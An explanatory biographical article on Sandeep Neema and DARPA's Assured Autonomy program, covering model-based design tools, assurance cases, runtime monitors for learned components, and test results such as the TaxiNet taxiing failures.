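# Sandeep Neema and the DARPA Assured Autonomy program

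## Model-based engineering at Vanderbilt, to 2016

Sandeep Neema is an engineer and computer scientist at Vanderbilt University in Nashville, Tennessee. Neema was a program manager from July 2016 to September 2022 at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds advanced research for the US military. SoS-VO's *Sandeep Neema*, a biography on a website for security researchers, credits Neema with having "conceived, developed, and managed" Assured Autonomy and two later programs. Assured Autonomy paid university and company teams to work out how to argue that a vehicle is safe when some of its parts learned their behavior from data. Its central idea was continual assurance, a safety argument that engineers keep checking and revising while the vehicle is in use.

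The established ways of showing that a software-controlled machine is safe assume that somebody can state what each part does, and a trained neural network does not fit that assumption. Neema came to this problem from the older tradition, having spent almost two decades at Vanderbilt working on tools that generate designs and code from formal models. DARPA funded much of that work.

### Machines, proofs and safety arguments

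A cyber-physical system (CPS) is a machine, such as a car, aircraft or undersea vehicle, in which software senses and controls physical processes. In *A Multi-Modeling Language Suite for Cyber Physical Systems*, written with engineers at Boeing, Neema, Bapty and colleagues (2010) attributed the difficulty of designing such machines to their physical and computational sides and to the interactions between the two. For example, a heavier battery lengthens a car's stopping distance, so the braking software has less time to react. The car may then need a faster processor, which draws more power from the battery.

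Formal verification is one way to gain confidence in such a machine. It is a mathematical proof that a model or program meets a stated property for every input the proof covers, whereas a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. However, a proof about a model applies to the real machine only if the model is accurate enough. If the model has the wrong value for tire grip, the car can still hit the wall even though the proof contains no errors.

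Few safety claims about a whole vehicle rest on proof alone, and engineers therefore assemble an assurance case: a structured argument that links a safety claim, through sub-claims, to evidence. Suppose the claim is that a car traveling at 50 kilometers an hour on a dry road will stop by itself before it hits a stationary obstacle. Three sub-claims could support it:

- The detector recognizes the obstacle at least 25 meters away. The evidence is a set of trials on a test track.
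- The software orders full braking within 0.2 seconds of detection. The evidence is a formal verification of the braking program's timing.
- The brakes slow the car by at least 7 meters per second every second. The evidence is a series of measurements on a dry road.

The claim follows from the sub-claims by arithmetic. The car covers about 2.8 meters before braking starts and 13.8 meters while braking, so it stops within 17 meters, with 8 meters to spare. If a trained neural network replaces the detector, the timing proof and the brake measurements still hold, but the track trials become weaker evidence, because nobody can tell from the network's internal numbers whether a gray trailer at dusk resembles its training data. Assured Autonomy addressed the sub-claim that depends on those trials.

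### Model-integrated computing and the search for designs

According to DARPA, Neema earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology in New Delhi and a master's at Utah State University. Neema then earned a doctorate at Vanderbilt, which the university's alumni record, *Sandeep Neema*, dates from August 1997 to October 2000. Neema did the doctoral work at Vanderbilt's Institute for Software Integrated Systems, founded in 1998. The institute, now called ICONS, recalls in *About Us* that "system" in those years meant a small computer network and its embedded software for tasks such as signal processing and control.

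The institute's characteristic method was model-integrated computing, in which engineers build formal models of a software-controlled system and generate analyses and code from them. They first define a domain-specific modeling language, a notation whose vocabulary comes from their own field (transmissions and engine controllers, say, or filters and signal processors) and whose rules determine which combinations are legal. They then describe each available component in that language, including its inputs, outputs and measured properties such as delay or cost. When they compose the components into a model of the whole system, the rules catch mismatched connections. Translation programs turn the finished model into whatever the project needs, such as simulator input, a timing analysis or the code that will run on the machine. Because these all come from the same model, the analysis and the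 code should describe the same system.

Neema's doctoral research addressed a difficult case for this method. *Model-Integrated Environment for Adaptive Computing* (Scott, Bapty and colleagues, 1998), which Neema co-wrote, considered embedded computers that must work in rapidly changing surroundings. These computers have to be small, but to run fast enough they need circuits tailored to each algorithm. Reconfigurable chips, whose circuitry can change after manufacture, could meet both needs, but they left the designer with many more decisions. Each computation could run in software or hardware, on any of several processors, and differently in each mode of operation.

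Neema added a construct called a template to the modeling language in *Design Space Representation and Management for Model-Based Embedded System Synthesis* (2001), a companion report to the dissertation, *System Level Synthesis of Adaptive Computing Systems* (2001). A template fixes a component's inputs and outputs and lists several possible implementations without choosing among them. A model with templates therefore describes a whole design space, whereas the usual practice was to model a single design. Designers then write constraints to rule out parts of the space. A constraint can specify that two implementations only work together, that a computation must run on a particular chip, or that power use must stay below a limit. Constraints can also depend on the system's mode. One of the report's examples requires a delay below 10 in "TerminalTracking" mode.

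Design spaces of this kind grow very quickly. In a hierarchy with four templates at each level and three alternatives per template, each template requires one decision, plus all the decisions inside the chosen alternative. The number of decisions at depth m is therefore k(m) = 4 × (k(m−1) + 1), starting from k(1) = 4, which gives 20 decisions for two levels and 84 for three. With three options for each decision, 1,728 basic components yield 3^84 designs, or roughly 10^40, too many for any computer to check one at a time.

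Neema applied the constraints to the whole design space at once by turning the space into a logical formula. *Constraint-Based Design-Space Exploration and Model Synthesis* (Neema, Sztipanovits and Karsai, 2003) gives a small example. A system can take one of three forms. Form 1 has three variants and form 3 has only one. Form 2 needs three parts, two of which come in two versions each, so it allows four combinations. Four true-or-false variables are enough to encode the resulting eight designs. Two variables pick the form, and in form 2 the other two pick the versions of its parts. The design space becomes a formula that is true whenever the variables describe a permitted design. A compatibility rule, that the first version of one part requires the first version of the other, becomes a second formula. Joining the two formulas with a logical "and" removes the one combination that breaks the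 rule and leaves seven designs, without anyone having to list all eight.

For large design spaces the formulas become unwieldy, so Neema stored them as ordered binary decision diagrams, compact graphs on which a computer can perform logical operations quickly. Neema reported pruning spaces of about 10^30 designs this way. Pruning was the first of several steps. In the report's example, constraints cut about 10^10 options to between 100 and 1,000, high-level simulation cuts those to between 5 and 10, and detailed simulation of the hardware leaves one or two for physical testing.

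The first stage is quick but imprecise. To keep the formulas manageable, the calculation of delay ignores scheduling and assumes that computations can run at the same time unless one needs another's output, so it gives a best-case estimate. The method therefore never discards a design that could have met the limit, but it may keep one that is too slow. This suits design work, because simulation can catch the slow designs later. In safety work, accepting a design that fails is the more serious mistake, so the remaining designs are best treated as candidates that still need checking. The order in which a designer applied the constraints did not affect the final answer, but a bad order could make the diagrams grow exponentially, and Neema left that problem open.

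The 2003 paper extended the method to the car industry. Building a model of an engine-and-transmission controller meant choosing 75 to 100 component models from thousands for each of 130 vehicle types, and a finished model had about 2,000 data connections. Neema and colleagues built DESERT (Design Space Exploration Tool) to do this work, starting from components modeled in Simulink, a commercial program for simulating control systems. DESERT reduced each component to its interfaces and parameters, encoded the design space, pruned it, and rebuilt the chosen design as a full Simulink model with all its data connections.

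People still had to construct the design space by hand, which according to the paper "requires significant effort", and guide the order in which the constraints were applied. The team hoped that a company would build up its design space gradually, as a by-product of ordinary product development. DESERT could evaluate properties that followed from a design's structure, such as compatibility and total cost, but predicting how a controller would behave on the road required simulation. The prototype was in field tests in real vehicle programs at the time, and the team worked closely with Ford's research laboratory. The paper describes the tool as useful for productivity but gives no measurements of time or money saved.

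### From DESERT to a combat vehicle

DARPA had sponsored the doctoral research, and Neema continued to work on its programs as a performer, the agency's term for an organization or researcher it funds. DARPA lists Neema as a participant in Model-based Integration of Embedded Systems, which was close in subject to the doctoral work, and in Transformative Apps, which developed smartphone software for soldiers, but it doesn't describe Neema's role in either. Neema's work on Adaptive Vehicle Make, a group of programs that aimed to cut the cost and time of developing military vehicles by a factor of five or more, is much better documented.

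META was the design-tool program within that group. DARPA's *Defense Manufacturing Revolution Moves Forward with META Contract Awards* (2010) announced 13 contracts, including two at Vanderbilt, one under Neema and one under Theodore Bapty. The goal was to make systems "correct-by-construction", meaning that the design process itself would guarantee the required properties and spare the manufacturer the usual rounds of building, testing and redesigning. Over twelve months, the contractors were to develop a common language for mechanical, electrical and software parts, a model-based design process, measures of complexity, and a way to produce "probabilistic certificates of correctness", which state how likely a design is to meet its requirements but do not prove that it will.

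Vanderbilt's share grew as its institute became lead integrator and developer of the open-source META tools. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt plays role in contests to build Marine combat vehicle* (2012) named Bapty, Neema and Larry Howard as leaders of the university's part in Adaptive Vehicle Make. The first phase brought in $5.2 million. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt wins $9.3M DARPA contract to evolve tools for military vehicle design* (2013) announced $9.3 million over two years to extend and mature the tools. Bapty and Neema were co-principal investigators, and the collaborators included groups from Georgia Tech, MIT and Oregon State University.

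In January 2013 DARPA opened the first of three planned contests to design an amphibious combat vehicle for the Marine Corps. The first contest covered the drivetrain and the other parts that make the vehicle move. More than 1,000 people in over 200 teams used Vanderbilt's META tools and online collaboration platform to simulate thousands of possible subsystems. A team of three people living in Ohio, Texas and California won the $1 million prize, and one of the other top designs came from a single person. Lt. Col. Nathan Wiedenman, the DARPA program manager, said the entries had validated the tools.

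That is fair about access, since a traditional procurement would probably not have let a team of one compete. The contest is weaker evidence for the factor of five, because the judges scored designs against set requirements for performance and manufacturability, and the results Vanderbilt University reported include no conventional team working on the same problem.

The division of labor had not changed much since DESERT. The META tools automatically combined and swapped components and analyzed the resulting vehicle as a whole, so a contestant could change one part and see the effect on the rest. People still had to build the libraries of component models, write the requirements and come up with designs worth analyzing. The whole process depended on those libraries, because a correct-by-construction process needs reliable models to build from. An engineer can write a usable model of a gearbox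 because the physics of gears is well understood, but nobody could write a comparable model of a neural network that recognizes pedestrians.

### The program manager's job

DARPA runs no laboratories of its own, so it influences research largely through its program managers. A program manager conceives a program, argues for it inside the agency, writes the call for proposals, selects the teams and sets the tests they must pass. Paul Eremenko, who managed META, for example, oversaw 13 contracts with shared goals and a twelve-month deadline, and the program measured progress on case studies built around a new infantry fighting vehicle for the Army. Managers usually come from universities, companies or other parts of government and stay for a few years, so they have reason to pick problems on which a funded team could show results soon.

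The program manager decides which question to fund and what will count as an answer, while the performers invent the methods and run the experiments. Neema can therefore be credited with the idea of Assured Autonomy, but not with a particular algorithm or flight test.

Neema joined DARPA in July 2016, moving from a research associate professorship and a senior research post at the Vanderbilt institute. DARPA contracts had supported both positions.

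## The 2017 plan for continual assurance

Neema had been at DARPA for about a year when the agency made Assured Autonomy public. In *Assured Autonomy*, a slide deck dated August 15, Neema (2017) explained the technical plan to prospective bidders. The next day, DARPA (2017) published an announcement quoting Neema on the reasons for the program. The case for the program was that safety standards did not cover machines that learn, and road testing could not fill the gap. Engineers should therefore build an argument that a machine meets explicit safety goals, and keep checking that argument while the machine is in use.

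### Standards and road tests

Engineers have traditionally shown that a system is safe by developing it to a strict standard and then testing it. Neema objected that these standards were mainly for "human-in-the-loop systems", in which a person helps control the system, and that existing methods assumed that systems, "once deployed, do not learn and evolve".

Either assumption can fail while the other holds. A driver can still brake if the car's electronics miscalculate a distance, but without a driver the electronics have to be right. A neural network that engineers freeze before deployment technically satisfies the second assumption, but it can still encounter conditions that were missing from its training data, so the safety evidence can go out of date even though the software hasn't changed.

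The obvious alternative is to drive the car until its accident record can be compared with that of human drivers. One of Neema's slides says this would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion. The distance and time come from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Their calculation does not include a cost.

Kalra and Paddock started from the US fatality rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and supposed that a driverless fleet was really 20% safer, at 0.872. They then worked out how far the fleet must drive before a statistical test could show the difference. They asked for 95% confidence, which means at most a 5% chance of declaring the fleet safer when it is not. They also asked for 80% power, which means that the test detects a real improvement of this size four times in five. If H is the human death rate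 per mile and λ is the fleet's, the number of miles is

n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

where 1.645 and 0.842 are the standard statistical values for that confidence and power. The answer is about 11.3 billion miles. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night all year at an average of 25 miles per hour, covers 21.9 million miles a year and would need 518 years.

The distance is so long because deaths are rare. Over 11.3 billion miles, there would be about 124 expected deaths at the human rate and 99 at the fleet's, and the test needs roughly that many to tell the two rates apart. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers would take 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for the same fleet. Showing a 20% improvement in reported crashes would take 65 million miles, or about three years. Road tests can therefore provide some evidence about ordinary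 crashes, and a larger fleet would finish sooner. But they are poorly suited to software that keeps changing, because measuring the effect of each substantial change takes many more miles.

Kalra and Paddock recommended adding other methods, including simulation and pilot studies, and warned that some uncertainty would remain even then. DARPA, however, thought simulation gave very little confidence about rare but severe accidents.

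### Explicit goals and provisional evidence

DARPA's announcement describes a goal-oriented approach as "arguably more suitable" for systems that learn. The older kind of standard prescribes how to develop a system, whereas a goal-oriented approach sets goals for the system and requires evidence that it meets them. Assurance cases already worked this way. Britain introduced safety cases after a committee observed in the 1970s that prescriptive rules encouraged thoughtless compliance and quickly went out of date.

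The plan's more distinctive feature was an argument that would keep changing after deployment. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases*, published in March 2017, had already described software that completes an unmanned undersea vehicle's assurance case during operation, when the last of the evidence becomes available. Neema's program extended the idea to machines with learned parts.

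*Assured Autonomy*, DARPA's web page for the program, defines a learning-enabled component (LEC) as a component whose behavior depends on background knowledge "acquired and updated through a 'learning process'" while it operates in a changing, unstructured environment. The definition deliberately covers many kinds of machine learning, including image classifiers and controllers that learn by trial and error. The page defines continual assurance as assurance of safety and correct function "provided provisionally at design time, and continually monitored, updated, and evaluated at operation-time". According to the page, an update may be necessary because both the system and its environment can change.

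Neema's slides use two braking systems to illustrate the problem. In a manual brake-by-wire system, the driver presses a pedal and electronics carry the command to the brakes. Engineers can model these parts, verify the models and test the hardware, and Neema marked this system as one for which they can provide assurance. The automatic version, which he marked as one for which they can't, brakes by itself to avoid a collision. It adds a vision sensor, a trained neural network that interprets the images, and a controller that learns how the car responds.

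In the slides, E is the evidence for the manual system and E′ is the evidence for the learning system. E′ is conditional evidence, which counts only while stated assumptions hold. All engineering evidence has conditions, and Neema acknowledged that ordinary assurance is only as good as its models and test coverage. But a learning system's conditions can fail faster and less predictably. Brake pads wear slowly enough for a mechanic to inspect them once a year, while a camera network can leave the conditions of its training within seconds, such as when the car drives into heavy rain, and no designer can list every such case beforehand. Neema proposed pairing conditional evidence with a monitor that checks its assumptions during operation.

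### How evidence passes between the teams

Neema divided the work into four technical areas:

- **Design for assurance** produces tools for modeling, proving and testing a system with learned parts. Its output is evidence, some of it conditional, together with the assumptions that somebody must check later.
- **Assurance monitoring and control** turns those assumptions into software that runs on the vehicle. Some monitors detect that incoming data no longer resemble the training data, and others enforce hard safety limits. This area also covers learning methods that respect such limits.
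- **Dynamic assurance** assembles the evidence into an assurance case that a computer can re-evaluate as reports arrive from the monitors.
- **Integration and experimentation** supplies vehicles, simulators and test problems to the other teams, and tries out their results.

The third group was to formulate the assurance case and guide the first two groups, so the structure of the safety argument would determine which proofs and monitors were worth building. Neema barred the organizations that supplied test platforms from working in the other three areas, which separated the people who set the problems from those who solved them. The plan called for two different platforms, to show that the methods did not depend on one kind of vehicle.

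The slides use an autonomous ship as an example. In the first phase, which would last 18 months, the ship would learn to recognize objects at sea, and the teams would build an assurance case for its compliance with the international rules against collisions. In the next two phases, of 15 months each, the ship would learn to follow an evading vessel and to predict how both vessels move. Only the last phase called for a physical demonstration.

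### One piece of evidence, from proof to updated case

Automatic braking also illustrates how conditional evidence could move through this structure. The steps below come from separate research projects, and no single vehicle contained all of them.

The first step is a proof. *NNV* (2020) presents a tool that calculates all the outputs a neural network can produce from a set of inputs. When an exact calculation is too hard, the tool computes a larger set that is certain to contain every real output. A proof of safety is still valid, but the tool may fail to prove that some safe systems are safe. One case study is a neural-network cruise control that adapts to the car ahead. For emergency braking, such a proof might show that the car stops in time if its distance estimate is off by less than 1 meter. If a camera network supplies the estimate, the proof is conditional evidence because it depends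 on the network being that accurate.

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) describes a monitor for such a network, built at Vanderbilt partly with DARPA money. In the simulation, a car approached a stopped vehicle at 90 to 100 kilometers per hour from about 100 meters away. Cai and Koutsoukos trained the camera network on 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. On test images with the same range of rain, its distance estimates were off by an average of 0.56 meters. In one run with heavier rain, the error grew to almost 11 meters and the car hit the stopped vehicle. The simulated rain affected only the images, not the car's grip, so the crash came from the distance estimates.

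The monitor cannot measure the error because it has no access to the true distance. Instead, it contains a second neural network that scores how unusual each image is compared with the training images. The monitor then calculates the fraction of 2,040 reference images, all from light rain, that are at least as unusual. This fraction is the p-value, so a small p-value means the image is unusual.

A single strange image should not stop a car, since it may only contain an unfamiliar traffic sign. The monitor therefore combines several p-values into a running number that becomes large only if small p-values keep arriving. In one version of the formula, each image multiplies the number by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.25 leaves the number unchanged and a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, so ten consecutive images with p-values of 0.01 multiply it by almost ten million.

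Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitor in 200 runs. With the best settings, it raised no false alarms in the 108 runs with light rain and detected the heavier rain in all of the other 92. The alarm came on average about two-thirds of a second after the rain passed the limit, during which a car at 90 kilometers per hour travels about 17 meters. They ended a run when the monitor raised an alarm, so the experiment does not show whether the car could then have avoided the collision.

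The last step is to change the safety argument. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes ReSonAte, a tool that starts from a diagram of the threats that can lead to an accident and the barriers that should prevent it. Engineers estimate in advance how often each threat occurs and how often each barrier works under different conditions, including the output of the monitors. During operation, the tool looks up the estimates for the current conditions and calculates a hazard rate λ. The probability of the hazard within time t is 1 − e^(−λt).

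Suppose, with invented numbers, that an obstacle appears once every ten minutes, and that automatic braking works 99% of the time without an alarm from the monitor but only 70% of the time with one. After an alarm, the hazard rate rises from 0.001 to 0.03 per minute, and the probability of a collision in the next ten minutes rises from 1% to 26%. If the assurance case allows at most 2%, its top claim no longer holds, and the car has to slow down or hand over control.

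This last link developed slowly. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020), which Assured Autonomy funded, warned that learning during operation can invalidate an accepted assurance case. It proposed ways to quantify assurance but left their use in live updates to future work.

### The illustrative targets

Neema's slides include a table of targets for the program's three phases. The table is marked as being for "illustration purposes", and bidders were to propose their own similar measures.

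| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system that the tools can verify | 10+ dimensions, no LECs | 20 dimensions, 1–2 LECs | 40 dimensions, 2–4 LECs | 100 dimensions, 4–6 LECs |
| Monitoring overhead | not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth | a hundredth | a thousandth |

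Dimensions here are the variables that describe the system's state, such as position and speed. Even a small camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so a tool that handles 100 dimensions can't necessarily handle a network that takes each camera pixel as an input.

The target for trials is the most ambitious, because it would leave only 10 to 100 trials. A hundred trials without a failure would show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Nearly all the confidence in the vehicle's safety would therefore have to come from proofs, simulations and monitors, which makes errors in those methods more serious.

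The overhead target set the share of the vehicle's normal computing resources that monitoring could use. On a desktop computer, Cai and Koutsoukos's faster monitor took about 2.2 milliseconds per image, and the camera network took 3.9. The monitor thus added more than half of the network's running time, though its share of a whole vehicle's computing would be smaller. A slower version took about 37 milliseconds. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, pointed out that a monitor and the network it checks share the same hardware, so a more accurate monitor can leave less time for the network. By designing the two together, they cut the estimated risk by 42.3% without using more resources.

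### Proof without a full specification

A full specification for a network that recognizes pedestrians would have to define, in terms of pixel values, every image that contains a pedestrian. Engineers use trained networks largely because they can't write such a definition.

The plan is therefore to prove something narrower. In the braking example, the proof's only assumption about the camera network is that its distance error stays within a limit, and a monitor checks for conditions in which the error might exceed that limit.

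This reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because the monitor measures how unfamiliar an image is, not how wrong the estimate is. In a second experiment, Cai and Koutsoukos painted misleading lines on a simulated road. The monitor detected the lines in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69 of them. The alarms in the other 36 runs only wasted time. It is more dangerous when the network gets a familiar-looking image badly wrong, because a monitor of this kind has no basis for raising an alarm. Engineers can estimate from tests how often that happens, but this evidence is statistical and has some of the same limits as road testing.

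Developers of verification tools have made a similar compromise as networks have grown. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), NNV now includes a method that scales better to larger networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

### Can a number express confidence?

Neema's slides asked the dynamic assurance teams to estimate confidence in an assurance case, but there was already reason to distrust such estimates. Fifteen months earlier, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), from NASA's Langley Research Center, had examined twelve techniques. Graydon and Holloway found examples in which nine of them gave implausible results. Of the other three, two lacked a worked example that they could reproduce, and the third had an example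 that was not suited to this kind of test.

In one of Graydon and Holloway's examples, the technique they were testing rated the evidence for the safety of a system with 21 hazards at 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced the evidence on one hazard with strong evidence against safety, the rating fell only to 0.77. They then merged 19 of the other hazards into a single entry, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the rating fell to 0.08. With a different technique, they reduced confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 85% to 0.1%, and confidence in the system's safety fell only from 89% to 86%.

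Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) replied to this critique in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, with support from ANSR, a later DARPA program. In their method, which they introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), reviewers first look for "defeaters" (reasons the argument might be wrong) and check that every claim follows logically from the claims below it. They calculate confidence only after the argument has passed these checks. In the example with 21 hazards, the one bad result would stop the review before an average could hide it.

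Bloomfield and Rushby also stopped using their earlier formula as a general method. It multiplied the confidence in all the supporting claims, so 20 independent claims at 95% each gave only 36% for the claim they supported. The new method uses different formulas depending on how the claims support each other, for example whether they cover separate hazards or check the same hazard in different ways.

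Bloomfield and Rushby's answer on bad evidence is convincing, but their answer on regrouping is weaker. They considered a case in which one claim has 95% confidence and another 50%, for an average of 72.5%. If somebody splits the first claim into ten, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%. They called this contrived, since each smaller claim would rest on less evidence and deserve a lower number. That is true only if assessors lower the numbers. An argument about method cannot settle such questions, and Graydon and Holloway had asked for experiments on them, such as whether different assessors reach similar results and whether high confidence goes with fewer accidents.

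*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0 to compare arguments with one another, but expresses doubt that the method yields a reliable absolute probability.

Continual assurance is also difficult because people cannot review an argument in the fraction of a second before a car must brake. Reviewers could instead approve several versions of the argument in advance, one for each combination of conditions, and let the vehicle only select among them. ReSonAte's precalculated tables are a step toward this, but 1,000 items of conditional evidence could produce far more combinations than people can review.

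### Standards in 2025 and 2026

Established standards grade how much care a component needs. DO-178C, for software in commercial aircraft, has levels from A to E, and ISO 26262, for cars, has levels from A to D. A manufacturer with a monitor, a changing assurance case and a proof about a neural network still has to show how these meet the required level.

Researchers had not settled on a common approach to continual assurance by late 2025. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) lists work on the same basic idea under names that include dynamic assurance cases, runtime certification and through-life assurance. In October 2026, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* listed problems that still needed research, including how to translate formal results into the terms of automotive, robotic and industrial standards,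 how to qualify verification tools, and how an assurance case should change over time. A software update that preserves a component's agreed interface may require only a local recheck, but one that changes the boundary between components can invalidate several claims at once.

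## Tests and public talks, 2018 to 2022

On May 7, 2018, as the funded teams were starting work, Neema gave a keynote on Assured Autonomy at High Confidence Software and Systems (HCSS), a conference in Annapolis, Maryland. HCSS's *Keynote Presentation* (2018) includes a biography but no summary of the talk. According to the agenda SoS-VO published, the next three speakers came from SRI International, Galois and Stanford University, and two of them spoke about applying formal methods to neural networks. Two weeks later, Neema told Inside Defense, a trade publication, that several companies would develop algorithms and test them on Boeing's equipment, including a modified Cessna and ground-based software testbeds. Northrop Grumman would also provide testbeds.

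In the tests that followed, the teams found failures in a neural network and made a vehicle respond safely to some of them, but the results did not show how close the program came to its 2017 targets.

### Three demonstrations

DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) described three demonstrations from the program's first phase, which lasted 18 months.

The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on taxiing, when an aircraft moves along the ground under its own power. They used a flight simulator and a small test aircraft, which had to follow a runway's centerline and avoid obstacles. In the live test, the software detected an obstacle and steered the aircraft around it. When it detected noise in the camera images or an obstructed view, it stopped the aircraft until it could safely continue. Collins Aerospace's *Run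 Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) explains the reasoning behind this kind of design. A neural network may still behave in surprising ways, but a monitor detects unsafe behavior and switches to a safe alternative. Ideally, engineers formally verify the whole arrangement.

HRL Laboratories worked with an Army vehicle research center on the Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. HRL's tools calculated the circumstances in which a neural network would be unsafe to use, and the team confirmed in simulation that those circumstances led to unsafe behavior. The MRZR then had to follow a planned path and drive around obstacles. A learned component sorted the points measured by a laser scanner into "ground" and "non-ground" so the vehicle could recognize what to avoid. HRL had verified that this component had certain mathematical properties, and a monitor measured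 how far the vehicle departed from the mathematical model.

Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected a structure on the seafloor without a map of the area. Vanderbilt built its part with ALC, a set of tools for designing, training and checking learned components. ALC extended the institute's older method to machine learning. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (2020) explains that developers describe the system, the training and the checks in domain-specific modeling languages, and the tools then run those steps automatically. Given basic guidance instead of detailed instructions, the vehicle completed in one mission what would usually take several.

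DARPA gave no figures, such as the number of trials, missed obstacles or false alarms, for any of the three. The main benefits it reported for the undersea vehicle were savings in time and energy, which are evidence of usefulness more than of safety. Neema called the tests significant progress but said that "important work needs to be done in subsequent phases" before anybody could deploy the technology. The second phase was to make the tools scale better, cover more hazards, handle environmental changes better, and improve how vehicles respond when something goes wrong.

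### How the taxiing network failed

The Berkeley team published detailed results on Boeing's taxiing system, TaxiNet. A neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centerline and how far its heading is off. A conventional controller steers the aircraft based on these two estimates. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

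In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) searched for failures with VerifAI, a toolkit that the Berkeley group had introduced in *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019). They wrote a small program that defined the range of conditions to test, including the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. VerifAI picked combinations from that range and ran each in a flight simulator for 30 seconds. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 meters off the centerline, it had 10 seconds to come within 1.5 meters of it and then had to stay there.

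VerifAI records whether each run passes or fails and scores it by its margin. For the basic requirement, the score is the smallest value of 1.5 − d during the run, where d is the distance from the centerline in meters. An aircraft that strays 2 meters scores −0.5, and one that strays 20 meters scores −18.5. A search algorithm can use these scores to move toward conditions that nearly cause a failure, and engineers can use them to see which conditions matter most.

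TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. Fremont and colleagues plotted the scores against each condition and found that TaxiNet did poorly in the dim early morning and about 1,450 meters along the runway, where another runway crosses it and hides the markings.

In a third pattern, which was harder to explain, TaxiNet did badly on clear afternoons, when the runway was bright and easy to see. The team noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the picture shortly after noon and suspected that it was causing the errors. They repeated the afternoon runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, and the erratic results disappeared. They also replaced the network's estimates with the true position and heading. The aircraft then passed every test it had failed, so the fault lay in the network, not the controller.

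Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on new images, keeping the training set the same size.

| Version | Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's original design | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Generic | Random samples from the full range of conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Evenly spread | Samples spread evenly over the same range | 83% | 0.6% |
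| Specialized | More images from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from covering the range of conditions better. Retraining removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but did not fix the trouble at the intersection, where even the specialized network usually strayed several meters, though it rarely left the runway. The specialized network also did worse than the other two retrained networks along the rest of the runway.

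Adding examples of a known failure could even make a network worse. When the team trained the generic network further with 20% more images, all from the intersection, its success rate fell from 82% to 73%. With 20% more ordinary images instead, it rose to 85%.

DARPA described the taxiing work as "provably enhancing system safety", but these results come from searches and statistics, not from a proof. The tests also used the same simulated runway that supplied the retrained networks' training images, so the results are weak evidence of how the networks would perform at other airports. Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate was clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and noted that TaxiNet was a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy.

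### Neema's four difficulties

On January 28, 2021, Neema joined a panel on how to test AI for military use. ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory for security research, published the slides in *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021). Neema's title slide is dated 2020, apparently by mistake. He listed four difficulties in assuring systems that learn, and the taxiing work illustrates all four.

A neural network's training data serves as its specification, because the network learns what it should do from examples. Nobody wrote a rule telling TaxiNet to ignore shadows, so if few of its examples show a shadow on the runway, nothing else defines the correct response.

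**Uncertainty is poorly characterized.** Neema warned on his slide that "undefined behaviors lurk around regions of well-defined behavior". A network can handle one image correctly and fail on another that looks almost the same to a person, without any sign of lower confidence. Hava Siegelmann, a former DARPA program manager on the same panel, gave the example of stickers too small for people to notice that fool an image classifier. In *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), Asaadi, Denney and Pai of SGT proposed estimating the uncertainty separately with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method whose margins of error usually widen where data are scarce.

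**Implementations are opaque and complex.** Testers of ordinary software measure coverage, such as the share of a program's instructions that the tests have run. Neema called such measures meaningless for learned components. A single image can make a neural network run nearly all its code, so testers who reach full coverage learn almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image. VerifAI instead varies outside conditions, such as the time of day and the position on the runway, but only those that somebody thought to include.

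**The system and its environment both change.** An update can invalidate earlier evidence. The specialized network, for example, improved at the intersection but got worse elsewhere. Engineers therefore have to repeat old tests after each update, even in conditions the update was not meant to affect.

Siegelmann drew a different lesson from the fourth difficulty. No training set can cover every possible future, and a system that never changes is easy to attack, so Siegelmann favored machines that keep learning. But Siegelmann's slides call such machines "impossible to predict", which makes continual assurance harder.

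Greg Zacharias, chief scientist of the Pentagon's office for operational testing, pointed out that safety monitors need testing too. Zacharias described certification methods as mostly manual and subjective, and said the office was already receiving test plans with partly autonomous components.

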